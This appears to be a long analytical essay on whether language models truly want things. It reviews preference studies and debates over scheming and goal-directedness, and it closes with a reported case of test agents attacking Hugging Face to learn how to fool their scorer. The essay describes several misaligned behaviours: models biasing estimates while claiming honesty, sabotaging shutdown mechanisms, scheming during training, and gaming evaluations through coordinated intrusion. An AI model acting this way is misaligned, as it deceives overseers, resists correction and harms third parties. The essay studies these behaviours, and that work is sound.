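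The models may not have believed that anyone would fund the outcomes. The main evidence against this is that harmful outcomes did make a difference in the same kind of prompt. Ackerman adds that the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion. This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out disbelief, because the aversion to harm might be a reflex triggered by words. Such a reflex could operate even when a model thinks the story is invented, while a preference for a good outcome could not.

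The models had room to write better, since texts written with encouragement easily beat texts from the baseline prompt. But when Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for a preferred outcome with texts from that same baseline, the former won only 48.6 percent of the time. The baseline was not neutral, because it promised funding for a children's hospital. However, the writing was also no better when 1,000 human lives were at stake than when the competition had no stated outcome, and larger differences in utility did not lead to larger differences in quality. Letting models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either.

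Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but left out the strongest available because of the cost. This is a serious limitation because coherence increases with capability, and its influence on behavior might too. They also did not run the competition with people. A translator might work equally carefully for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, and nobody would conclude from this that she has no values.

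### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A model can act on a preference in one kind of task but not in another. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring several marks for the same dispositions. The researchers measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations by asking each model to choose between pairs. In separate conversations, they observed how each model acted when the recipients came up in other tasks.

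Models' preferences among recipients closely predicted the advice they gave. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give to, how a model ranked the recipients correlated with how often it recommended them at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. But asking which of two recipients to support is very similar to asking which one the model prefers. The correlation for that question was even higher than the correlation between two ways of measuring the preferences, which was 0.91 or 0.92. The advice may therefore be closer to a repetition of the model's original answers than to a consequence of them.

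Refusals are better evidence, because the original questions did not ask about them. All five models more often refused to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing. When they refused to choose between recipients they ranked high, they nearly always wrote that the decision was personal, but for recipients they ranked low, they often gave other reasons, such as a need to stay neutral.

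The link mostly disappeared when Slama and colleagues measured how well the models performed tasks. Models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after reading that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipient to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, no model showed a significant effect, although these tests were too small to detect a weak one.

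Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may lead them to do their best for any user, which would hide the influence of their preferences. The preferences would then be real but outweighed, like a doctor's dislike of a patient whom she treats with full care, and they could still matter when instructions are vague. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text that produce consistent rankings but have little effect on anything else. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by varying how strongly they train a model to be helpful.

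### When models can decline to choose

Multiple-choice tests may create some of the preferences they seem to measure. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between pairs. They compared this stated ranking with a revealed one, based on what the models chose in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. Some versions of the test required a choice, while others also let the model answer that the options were equal or that it depended.

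The two rankings matched much better when models could give neutral answers about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, probably because the neutral answers removed comparisons about which the model had no real preference. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

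Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings, and some models gave so many that few choices remained to compare. The fall therefore does not establish that the models' choices contradict their stated values. On the abstract questions, models answered neutrally 48 to 100 percent of the time. This suggests that many pairs of values have no definite order for a model, so a correlation calculated from forced choices can make a model's values look more or less unified than they are.

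The dilemmas were hypothetical too, so even the revealed ranking comes from the models' answers rather than their actions. Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If the model endorsed that ranking, the reminder should have brought its choices closer to it. The effect was inconsistent, and the Claude models' choices moved further away.

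### Points against deletion

A value should influence choices more when more is at stake. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with a game in which a model chooses one, two or three points and aims to score as high as possible. In most versions, taking three points brings the model a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, less computing power or more human oversight. In another version, choosing two points earns it free time. They varied the size of the penalty or benefit from 0 to 10 and repeated each version 50 times at every level, for eight models and six kinds of stakes.

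The size of the stakes had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and type of stake. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five combinations as coherent trade-offs and found no trade-off in 26. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points while the risk of deletion was low and stopped when the risk reached about the middle of the scale. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at the slightest risk of deletion but ignored most of the other stakes. Such selective reactions look more like responses to separate triggers than a general concern for the model's own future.

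Taking three points every time is weak evidence that a model has no preferences, because it was instructed to maximize its score. An obedient employee may also accept unpleasant consequences to finish a task. Giving up points may not show a preference either, because the model could be continuing a familiar story about a machine that fears deletion.

This study comes nearest to sorting dispositions into kinds, since it places each combination in one of four classes, from an adaptive trade-off to none. But Mikaelson and colleagues set the boundaries between the classes, using conventional thresholds for effect size and rules for how smoothly the choices had to change. GPT-4o's choices about deletion varied across the full possible range, yet counted as a weak trade-off because they did not change steadily. The procedure would have produced four classes even if the results had been spread evenly.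 Claude Sonnet 4.5's sudden switch does not show that valuing has a sharp boundary either, because a person whose concern for her safety is a matter of degree can still have an exact minimum payment she would accept for taking a risk.

### Preferences that do affect behavior

Other experiments have found that models' preferences affect their behavior as well as their answers to questions about preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models tended to pick the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models, even though they generally write longer texts when unrestricted.

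The models also chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and almost always favored questions that would lead them to write the sort of text they produce when free to write anything. Their preferences were usually strong enough that they would choose the most popular kind of question over the least popular 97 percent of the time. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, as in Mazeika and colleagues' study, but here the choices determined what the model did next.

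This is evidence that some preferences guide action. Still, choosing a task is different from working hard at it. A model might favor a question only because it can easily produce a likely answer. Its preference would then be closer to a habit of writing certain kinds of text than to a concern for anything. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one kind of task over another, so their results leave open whether these dispositions are values.

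In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues studied preferences that influence a model's answers when they should not. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. The user will donate to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one run, only an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million. It revised its assumptions several times, repeatedly wrote that it was being honest, and gave a final estimate of 36 million.

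These results seem to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's, but the tasks differ in important ways. A model can change its estimate without extra work, and the estimate directly determines which cause gets the money. A better essay takes work to write and only improves the chance of winning a competition. The bet also sets a good cause against a bad one, while Zhou and Ackerman mostly compared outcomes that were good to different degrees. A preference for good over bad may affect behavior much more than the finer distinctions in a fitted ranking.

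In some of their tests, Betley and colleagues inferred a model's values from the same bias that the values were supposed to explain. For example, Claude models rated the AI bubble less likely to burst when a user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. This could come from a preference for Anthropic, or from favorable descriptions of the company in the training text. Their test of leisure activities avoids this problem. They asked models which activities they preferred and then, in a separate conversation, asked them to pick one of two at random for a user. Several models' supposedly random picks matched their stated preferences. An exploratory experiment also found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of effect and did not find it.

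The most direct evidence that the marks rise together comes from Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models to rate their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between repetitions, and predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate conversation. The ratings also correlated with the model's performance, as judged by another language model, at between 0.33 and 0.41. Nahum and colleagues note that this is about as strong as the link between motivation and performance in people.

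These ratings are hard to interpret because they compare different tasks. A low rating for counting to a billion may be a prediction of poor performance, which would match the model's actual performance even if motivation played no part. The ratings did depend partly on the model's self-reported ability. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

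Nahum and colleagues also ran tests in which the task stayed the same. Telling a model that its work was meaningless reliably led to shorter and worse answers. Promises of money and appeals to a higher purpose always raised the ratings, but their effects on the work were mixed. Zhou and Ackerman also found it easier to worsen a model's work than to improve it, since harmful outcomes made the writing worse but attractive ones did not make it better. The five models are old, and two are very small.

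### Whose preferences do the reports describe?

A model's report about itself can predict its behavior without being specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models know their own tendencies. They measured how often models did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, lie under pressure or break a rule while using tools, and asked the models to predict these rates.

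When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model only a description of the situations, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with its own behavior. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But its answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behavior at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched its behavior even better, at 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. The most advanced models tested were no better than the others at identifying what was distinctive about their own behavior.

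This is a problem for anyone who takes a model's statement that it values honesty as evidence that it does. It also suggests checking the more positive results by testing whether another model's answers predict a model's behavior as well as its own do. Wang and colleagues found that different models usually favor the same kinds of question, and Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more similar as the models get larger. So if a model's ranking of charities predicts its advice, another model's ranking might predict that advice nearly as well. Nahum and colleagues' ratings could also predict performance because every model finds the same tasks easy. If another model's answers work equally well, the prediction is weak evidence about what is inside this model, although a shared preference can still be a value, just as most people value their children.

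Models differed widely on some of the tests, such as those on following rules while using tools, so they had distinctive tendencies to report. Their descriptions of themselves failed to capture these tendencies, but the results do not show that models lack stable dispositions of their own. This separates having a value from being able to state it, which usually go together in people, at least roughly.

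### Which predictions fit the evidence?

The marks are partly correlated. Preferences that are coherent in multiple-choice questions also show up in advice, refusals, choices of task and estimates that are hard to check, which would be surprising if the marks were completely independent. But in the best-controlled experiments, the connection between these preferences and effort or quality is weak or absent, and models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior poorly. The evidence therefore fits a smaller cluster better than it fits a tight cluster or a set of unrelated dimensions. In this smaller cluster, a model's choices among options are connected with one another but only loosely with how hard it works for what it chooses.

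Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the evidence comes from different models, preferences and tasks. Slama and colleagues measured several effects of the same preferences in five models, and the pattern varied. In one model, preferences predicted advice, refusals and accuracy in the expected direction. In another, they predicted advice just as well, but accuracy was slightly lower for preferred recipients. Whether the marks form a cluster may depend on how a developer trained the model. Coherence and strength of preference both increase with capability, but this is weaker evidence for a cluster than it seems, because capability could increase each of them separately.

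None of these experiments tests the prediction that dispositions fall into two groups. Nearly all of them start with preferences that look like values, such as preferences about lives or charities, and leave out plain habits, such as ending every answer with a summary, so they have no clear examples of a second group. Most also report averages and correlations, which would look much the same whether the difference was sharp or graded, and Mikaelson and colleagues chose the boundaries of their classes in advance.

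A suitable experiment would measure perhaps 200 dispositions in one model, including habits of style, tendencies to refuse, elicited preferences and concerns that show in long tasks. Researchers would score each disposition by the same criteria, including whether it survives rewording, whether it influences tasks that don't mention it, and whether it changes when the model learns relevant facts. They could then check whether two groups describe the scores better than one continuous spread and whether the same groups appear in other models. The sample would have to include many unclear cases, because choosing only obvious habits and obvious candidates for values would produce two groups by design.

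## Do arguments about AI risk need models to have real goals?

Many arguments about AI risk rely on claims about what future models will want, whether or not models' dispositions fall into two groups. One of the most disputed arguments is about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a chance of about 25 percent that standard training would make a model a schemer if the model was goal-directed, understood its own situation, and was somewhat more capable than a person. Critics objected that the case for scheming treats a goal as a distinct thing inside the model, when talk of goals may only be a way to sort patterns in what models do. If the critics are right, the danger might not exist, or it might just need to be described differently.

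### Counting the possible goals

Carlsmith examined what he called the counting argument. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins:

1. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to want gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because scoring well now may help it to pursue that goal later.
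3. So among the possible models that score well, many more are schemers than not.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith himself doubted the last step, which would follow if training picked at random among the models that score well. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals, a hundred extra steps cancel that advantage, which is few compared with the more than a million steps that training a very large model may take. He compared the inference to guessing that a man ate Chinese food because his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, when he may prefer Mexican food.

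Carlsmith found a looser version of the argument persuasive. Many different goals would lead to scheming, so without a good reason to think training selects against it, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He did see one such reason, because schemers have to do extra reasoning. By his rough estimate, working out that good behavior serves its goal might use a thousandth of a model's computation, while a simpler goal might save only a millionth of its parameters.

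### A slot for goals

The counting argument is easiest to follow if a model's goal could change while everything else about the model stayed the same. Carlsmith described this picture as a "goal slot" attached to a goal-pursuing engine. The engine contains the model's knowledge and ability to plan, and the slot contains the goal. Replacing gold coins with paperclips in the slot would change what the model pursues without changing the engine.

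In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith calls a system built like this clean. A messy system has a tangle of habits, impulses and desires, with no clear line between its goals and its abilities. He thinks the difference is a spectrum, with people somewhere in the middle. A person can plan almost any task described to her, but she may also take a cookie only because she walked past the jar.

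Messy goals could make scheming harder. In Carlsmith's example, two equally capable men apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred loves the work itself. Fred will probably do the job better, because the compassion that makes Bob want to donate will also make him feel horrified and push the animals into their cages less roughly. If models are similar, one that only pretends to care about its task may score lower than one that really does, and training would favor the second. Carlsmith allows that AIs could be different, and that some people, such as spies, work well for governments they despise.

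### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued against both the counting and the idea of a goal slot. They began with a parallel argument about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and in one experiment the training data contained only 992. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers give wrong answers almost everywhere else, so someone who counted functions would expect the network to fail on new problems. The network solved new problems correctly, as Nanda and colleagues' network eventually did.

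According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments rest on a misuse of the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give outcomes equal probabilities when we have no reason to favor any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle, the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disk. A "random goal" is similarly undefined until we specify how training generates goals.

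The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle only to whatever explains everything else, which might save the counting argument. If goals explain behavior, we could spread our probabilities evenly over goals but not over behaviors, and so avoid the false prediction about addition. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic in this way "goal realism" and reject it. On their own view, "goal reductionism", a model learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and people may then find it useful to describe the result as a goal. This view is close to interpretationism, and they cite Dennett as an ally.

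One of their reasons is that a goal slot would be hard to learn. A model with a slot has to keep information that could help with any goal it might have, and it cannot take shortcuts that work only for its present task. Carlsmith had similarly argued that a bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons about every trade, although the rules would fail in another market. But he also saw pressure toward explicit planning, because developers want models that can do many kinds of work and deal with unexpected obstacles, and planning is well suited to that.

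Belrose and Pope also argue that a system can have an explicit inner objective without pursuing it in any general way. For example, a hospital might plan operations with a program that generates possible plans using a language model, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. What the program does depends on the plans the language model tends to write as well as on the classifier. If one in a billion of the language model's plans involved blackmail, a batch of 1,000 plans would include blackmail only about one time in a million.

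Belrose and Pope say that generating far more plans would not make the program cunning either. It would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That would be disastrous for the patients, but the program would not be scheming. The example shows that an inner objective is not enough for scheming. However, this program judges plans by their resemblance to earlier ones, without predicting their consequences. A system that did predict them might pursue its objective much more consistently. Belrose and Pope expect more realistic systems to have the same basic weakness, but they offer no experiment to show it.

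Belrose and Pope's last argument against goal realism uses the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that aimed at black dots would eat just as well as one that aimed at flies. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of these the frog aims at, and because natural selection could not settle it, he attacked the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in instead rejecting Fodor's assumption that frogs have goals with exact contents. Evolution only had to produce frogs that catch flies where frogs live. Similarly, they argue, training only has to produce models that behave well in the situations those models are likely to encounter.

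But the difference between snapping at flies and snapping at dots matters as soon as someone throws pellets into the pond. A frog that snaps at the pellets will go hungry whether or not it has an exact inner goal. For a model, a similarly unfamiliar situation might be its first real opportunity to escape human control.

### From reductionism to unlikely scheming

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Goal reductionism alone doesn't support such a low number, because we can also describe scheming as a pattern of behavior. A schemer does what its developers want while they can still correct it, and stops once it can get away with something else. Belrose and Pope hold that a system's goal can't change without changing what the system would do in some possible situation, so on their view an honest model and a schemer must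 behave differently in at least one. A reductionist therefore still has to estimate how likely training is to produce each pattern.

Refuting the counting argument doesn't show that scheming is unlikely either, because a bad argument for a claim isn't evidence against it. Belrose and Pope therefore need evidence that training works against scheming, and they briefly offer some. Scheming seems to require long chains of reasoning, which are hard to fit into a network that behaves like a collection of shallow ones. It also requires a sudden change of behavior in response to a subtle cue, whereas networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually. A goal realist could accept both points. The first has also become weaker, since models now write out long reasoning before they answer and don't have to fit all of it into a single pass through the network.

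One of the two later explained that the section on goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of the indifference principle. They had not meant to deny that some AIs could be well described as having goals.

### Replies from Carlsmith and Wentworth

Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some behavior. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and because he represents that goal and how the flight would achieve it. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a thin sense. But a model that reasoned about its goals as strategically as people do would meet a more demanding standard for having them. So the dispute over realism is partly about how future models will think, which researchers can investigate.

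He also questioned how much the addition example proves. Knowing that a man likes golf and ignores the many cinemas in his town tells us little about where he eats. Similarly, knowing that training avoids solutions that memorize sums tells us little about scheming, unless the same bias works against both.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thought that Belrose and Pope's overall conclusion about goals was mostly true of language models but false of people. He pointed out that a reductionist could identify a goal with a mechanism inside a system instead of a pattern in its behavior. He also argued that training a network as a whole doesn't prevent it from developing separate parts, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they are still very modular.

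Wentworth thought compression could support a better counting argument. A general ability to search for solutions takes less space to store than a separate solution to every problem, so training might favor it for the same reason that it favors learning addition over memorizing sums. One of the essay's authors replied that nobody had defined "search" clearly enough to support this. Wentworth agreed that there was no good definition yet and doubted that the language models of the time contained such a search. He did think they could imitate one by writing out their reasoning. This worked badly in early 2024 and works much better now, so a model's written reasoning may supply some of the planning that its internal structure lacks.

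The argument about counting continued in 2025 and 2026. Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent when done properly. A simple program leaves more of the available space free to contain anything, so it has more versions than a complicated one. One would therefore expect from counting versions that networks will learn to add. But he thought counting was almost no evidence of doom if there were other reasons to rule out scheming, and he was unsure how well the idea of a schemer fit current language models.

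*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes the middle position that a count is some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it has to do with how training works. The paper draws a comparison with biology, where perhaps very few of the possible animals as intelligent as a mouse have legs, yet evolution produces legs without much difficulty. We don't know whether it is similarly easy to set up training that reliably produces models that don't kill people.

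### How much goal-directedness is dangerous?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that even if future models have goals in some sense, they might not have them to a dangerous degree. The danger is easiest to see for a utility maximizer, a system that always does whatever best achieves its aims. Almost any resource could be useful to such a system, so it would have a reason to take control of nearly everything. But no physical system could do all the necessary calculations, so real systems only approach this ideal. Grace suggested a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees, with people somewhere in between.

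Pressure toward more goal-directedness need not push a system all the way along this spectrum. Grace imagined a robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to tidy it. Businesses might prefer systems like this, just as employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

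Some researchers expect systems to make themselves more consistent, because contradictory preferences are self-defeating. Grace gave an example in which this fails. A system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It now likes bananas, oranges, and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences remain inconsistent. She thought such failures were probably less common than improvements, but she did not know.

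She concluded that the pressures are limited in strength, so an argument for catastrophe depends on both how far they will move a given kind of system and how far it would have to move before disaster followed. The second quantity is probably not a single point. It depends on whether a system keeps the same aim from one task to the next, how far ahead it plans, whether it tries to get around human oversight, and whether it looks for methods that nobody has shown it. It also depends on how capable the system is and how well people have protected themselves. A defender of the risk argument would have to show that useful work requires systems inside the dangerous region. If useful work doesn't require them, developers could stop before reaching that region, although competition might lead them to continue.

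A graded change in goal-directedness could still have abrupt effects. Suppose escaping from a company's computers takes 20 steps, and at each step the system has some probability of continuing with the plan instead of doing something else. If that probability is 0.5, the system completes the plan about one time in a million. At 0.9 it succeeds 12 percent of the time, and at 0.99, 82 percent. These figures assume that the system never returns to the plan after a lapse and that nobody stops it. So if today's models are too inconsistent to carry out a long plan, that may be only weak evidence that slightly more consistent ones would also fail.

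### Wanting as steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think wanting comes in degrees, but they are much more pessimistic than Grace. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superhuman AI would have aims incompatible with human survival and would be able to achieve them. They do not claim it would have feelings. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, explains that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. In this sense, a chess engine wants to win and to protect its queen. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, also on the site, recommends predicting the engine as Dennett did, by asking which move is most likely to win.

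*The Road to Wanting* describes how such behavior could develop by small steps. A rock rolls downhill but does not steer around ravines. A thermostat keeps a house warm, but if its thermometer sticks at 67 degrees, it will run the heater forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she inspected the inside. He moved the cricket a few inches forty times, and each time she dragged it back and inspected again. A wasp from another colony changed her routine after two or three repetitions. A beaver can probably do much more, such as noticing that one kind of twig breaks and fetching another.

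Yudkowsky and Soares claim that each step toward flexible planning makes an animal or an AI more successful. For example, a driver who has learned the map can plan new journeys, while one who has memorized a list of turns can make only one. Planning is useful even well below the human level, or mice would not have evolved brains more flexible than a spider's. This is a good reason to expect more wanting in more capable AIs, but it does not show how much wanting is dangerous, which was Grace's question.

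It also does not show that AIs will want the wrong things. Here the book's website relies on the claim that there are many ways to perform well in training, which resembles the counting argument. A critic answered with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to go right rather than to get the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. So a small amount of varied data can sometimes correct a wrong aim. But this remedy depends on the program visibly failing when the coin moves, and a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was as long as it thought it was in training.

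In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects to the word "want". He argues that a computer only follows instructions, and that treating it as an agent replaces a mechanism with a metaphor. He regards any goal-oriented behavior in AI as a property of its training, not as evidence of independent agency. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends only on the behavior. If a model overcomes obstacles to reach an outcome, it is no less dangerous to the people in its way when that behavior comes from training.

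A more serious problem is that steering in one setting may not extend to others. A critic quoted in the newsletter Human Progress noted that no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate. The critic's further claim that language models don't resist interruption either is wrong about some recent models. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, Palisade Research found that several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a simple task. This may be only a habit of finishing tasks and not a lasting value. Still, these models dealt with an obstacle outside the task itself, which a chess engine never does.

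### Which arguments need an inner goal?

All these arguments depend on how a model behaves in situations unlike those in training, but they make different assumptions about what causes that behavior. A simple habit of moving right was enough to make the program run past the coin, so it didn't need an inner goal. Yudkowsky and Soares' argument requires a system that finds new ways to reach an outcome in many settings, which takes more than a few fixed habits. But the system doesn't need a separate component that stores its goal, since, as Carlsmith observes, people seek power even though their goals are messy.

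Scheming in Carlsmith's sense requires something more specific, namely some representation of the model's goal that guides its plans, much as Fodor required for desire. A schemer behaves well because it has calculated that this will bring it power, so it must stop behaving well if the calculation changes. The representation could be written in the model's reasoning instead of stored in its parameters, and it need not be separate from the model's abilities.

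Whether a model's goal is separate from its abilities matters most when a schemer plans to protect that goal from training. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith discusses the idea that once a model is trying to score as well as possible, training will improve its abilities and leave its goal unchanged. He notes that this makes most sense if goals and abilities are separable. If they are mixed together, training that improves the abilities may also change the goal, and good behavior would not protect it. Even a separate goal might drift. Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that a scheming model behaves the same way in training whatever its final goal is, so training no longer holds that goal in place.

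Even a reductionist should take seriously the possibility that models learn to scheme from human writing. Commenting on later experiments in which language models appeared to scheme, Carlsmith considered whether they were playing a character whose outlook leads to scheming, or imitating people's dislike of having their values changed. Belrose and Pope themselves expect models to pursue the kinds of goals that their training data illustrate. Human writing describes many politicians and job applicants who hide their motives to get what they want, and a model could learn that pattern without having a goal slot.

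## What does "the model wants this" mean on each view?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. This claim about what the agents wanted means something different on each view of wanting.

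### The evidence about motive

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to attack a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. By one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow such an attack. The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI did not use that check. Some agents hoped that records stored at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so they could fool it.

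Most of the evidence about motive comes from what the agents wrote while reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and tag each agent's apparent reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
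| shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the top two tags, since 97 and 89 add up to 186. The claim that one motive outweighed the other therefore depends on Sol's choice of a primary motive for each agent. Sol chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 percent, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want the records to learn about the scorer. They did not have time to check the tags in detail. They also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and Sol itself accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the incident.

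The agents' behavior gives some independent support. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so an answer key would have been little use to them. One agent, which coordinated much of the research into cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its evaluation. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Another agent prepared a way to send its peers information about the scorer, but deleted it minutes before submitting its work because keeping it might have made the agent fail its own task. These choices suggest that the agents wanted information about the scorer as a means to a passing score.

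### One claim on four views

Suppose that researchers had convinced the agents, before the attack, that the scorer checked only the flag. The claim to test is that the agents wanted to learn about the scorer more than they wanted the answers:

| View | What makes the claim true | Evidence that bears on it | Prediction if agents learn that only the flag counts | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
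| Cluster or degree view | the interest in the scorer has more of the marks of wanting, or has them more strongly | stated reasons, choices, sacrifices, reactions to new facts | the interest fades, because it responds to reasons | agents that find information about the scorer ignore it |
| Cutoff view, with an inner state as the cutoff | a representation of learning about the scorer plays the role of a desire, and plays it more strongly than any representation of getting the answers | internal activity, and what changes when researchers edit it | the representation stops guiding the agents' plans | no such representation guides the plans |
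| Interpretationism | the best explanation of the agents' behavior gives more weight to the scorer than to the answers | how well this explanation predicts choices compared with its rivals | agents submit the flags they have and leave Hugging Face alone | a rival, such as "they copy other agents", predicts better |
| Quasi-desires | we can interpret the behavior as wanting the information more | the same behavior, with no question about whether the desire is real | the same as for interpretationism | no reasonable interpretation ranks the two this way |

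The predictions are almost the same on every view, because an agent that wants information only as a means should stop looking once the information is useless. An agent curious about scorers for their own sake would keep looking, and one that only copied its peers would keep attacking for as long as they did. The experiment would therefore separate three explanations that the transcripts do not. But it would be hard to run on the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because the investigators could not query that model and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

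On the cutoff view, whether the claim is true depends on which cutoff is used. If wanting requires at least the potential for consciousness, as Searle thought, and the agents lacked it, then the claim is false however well it predicts their behavior. Fodor's requirement is easier to meet, since he required only a representation that plays the role of a desire. The agents' written reasoning may have been one, because they wrote down what they hoped to learn and then acted on it. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what causes its behavior, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the agents' internal activity.

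An interpretationist has to compare "the model wanted to learn about the scorer" with rival explanations, including one from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions. Both explanations account for why the agents went there, and they differ mainly in what the agents would look for. If an agent looked for both solutions and information about the scorer, there may be no fact about which it wanted more, as with Dennett's two theories about Ella. There can still be a fact about the group, since twice as many agents seemed to be after information about the scorer as after solutions. The claim about "the model" is then shorthand for a tendency among hundreds of agents, some of which had other priorities.

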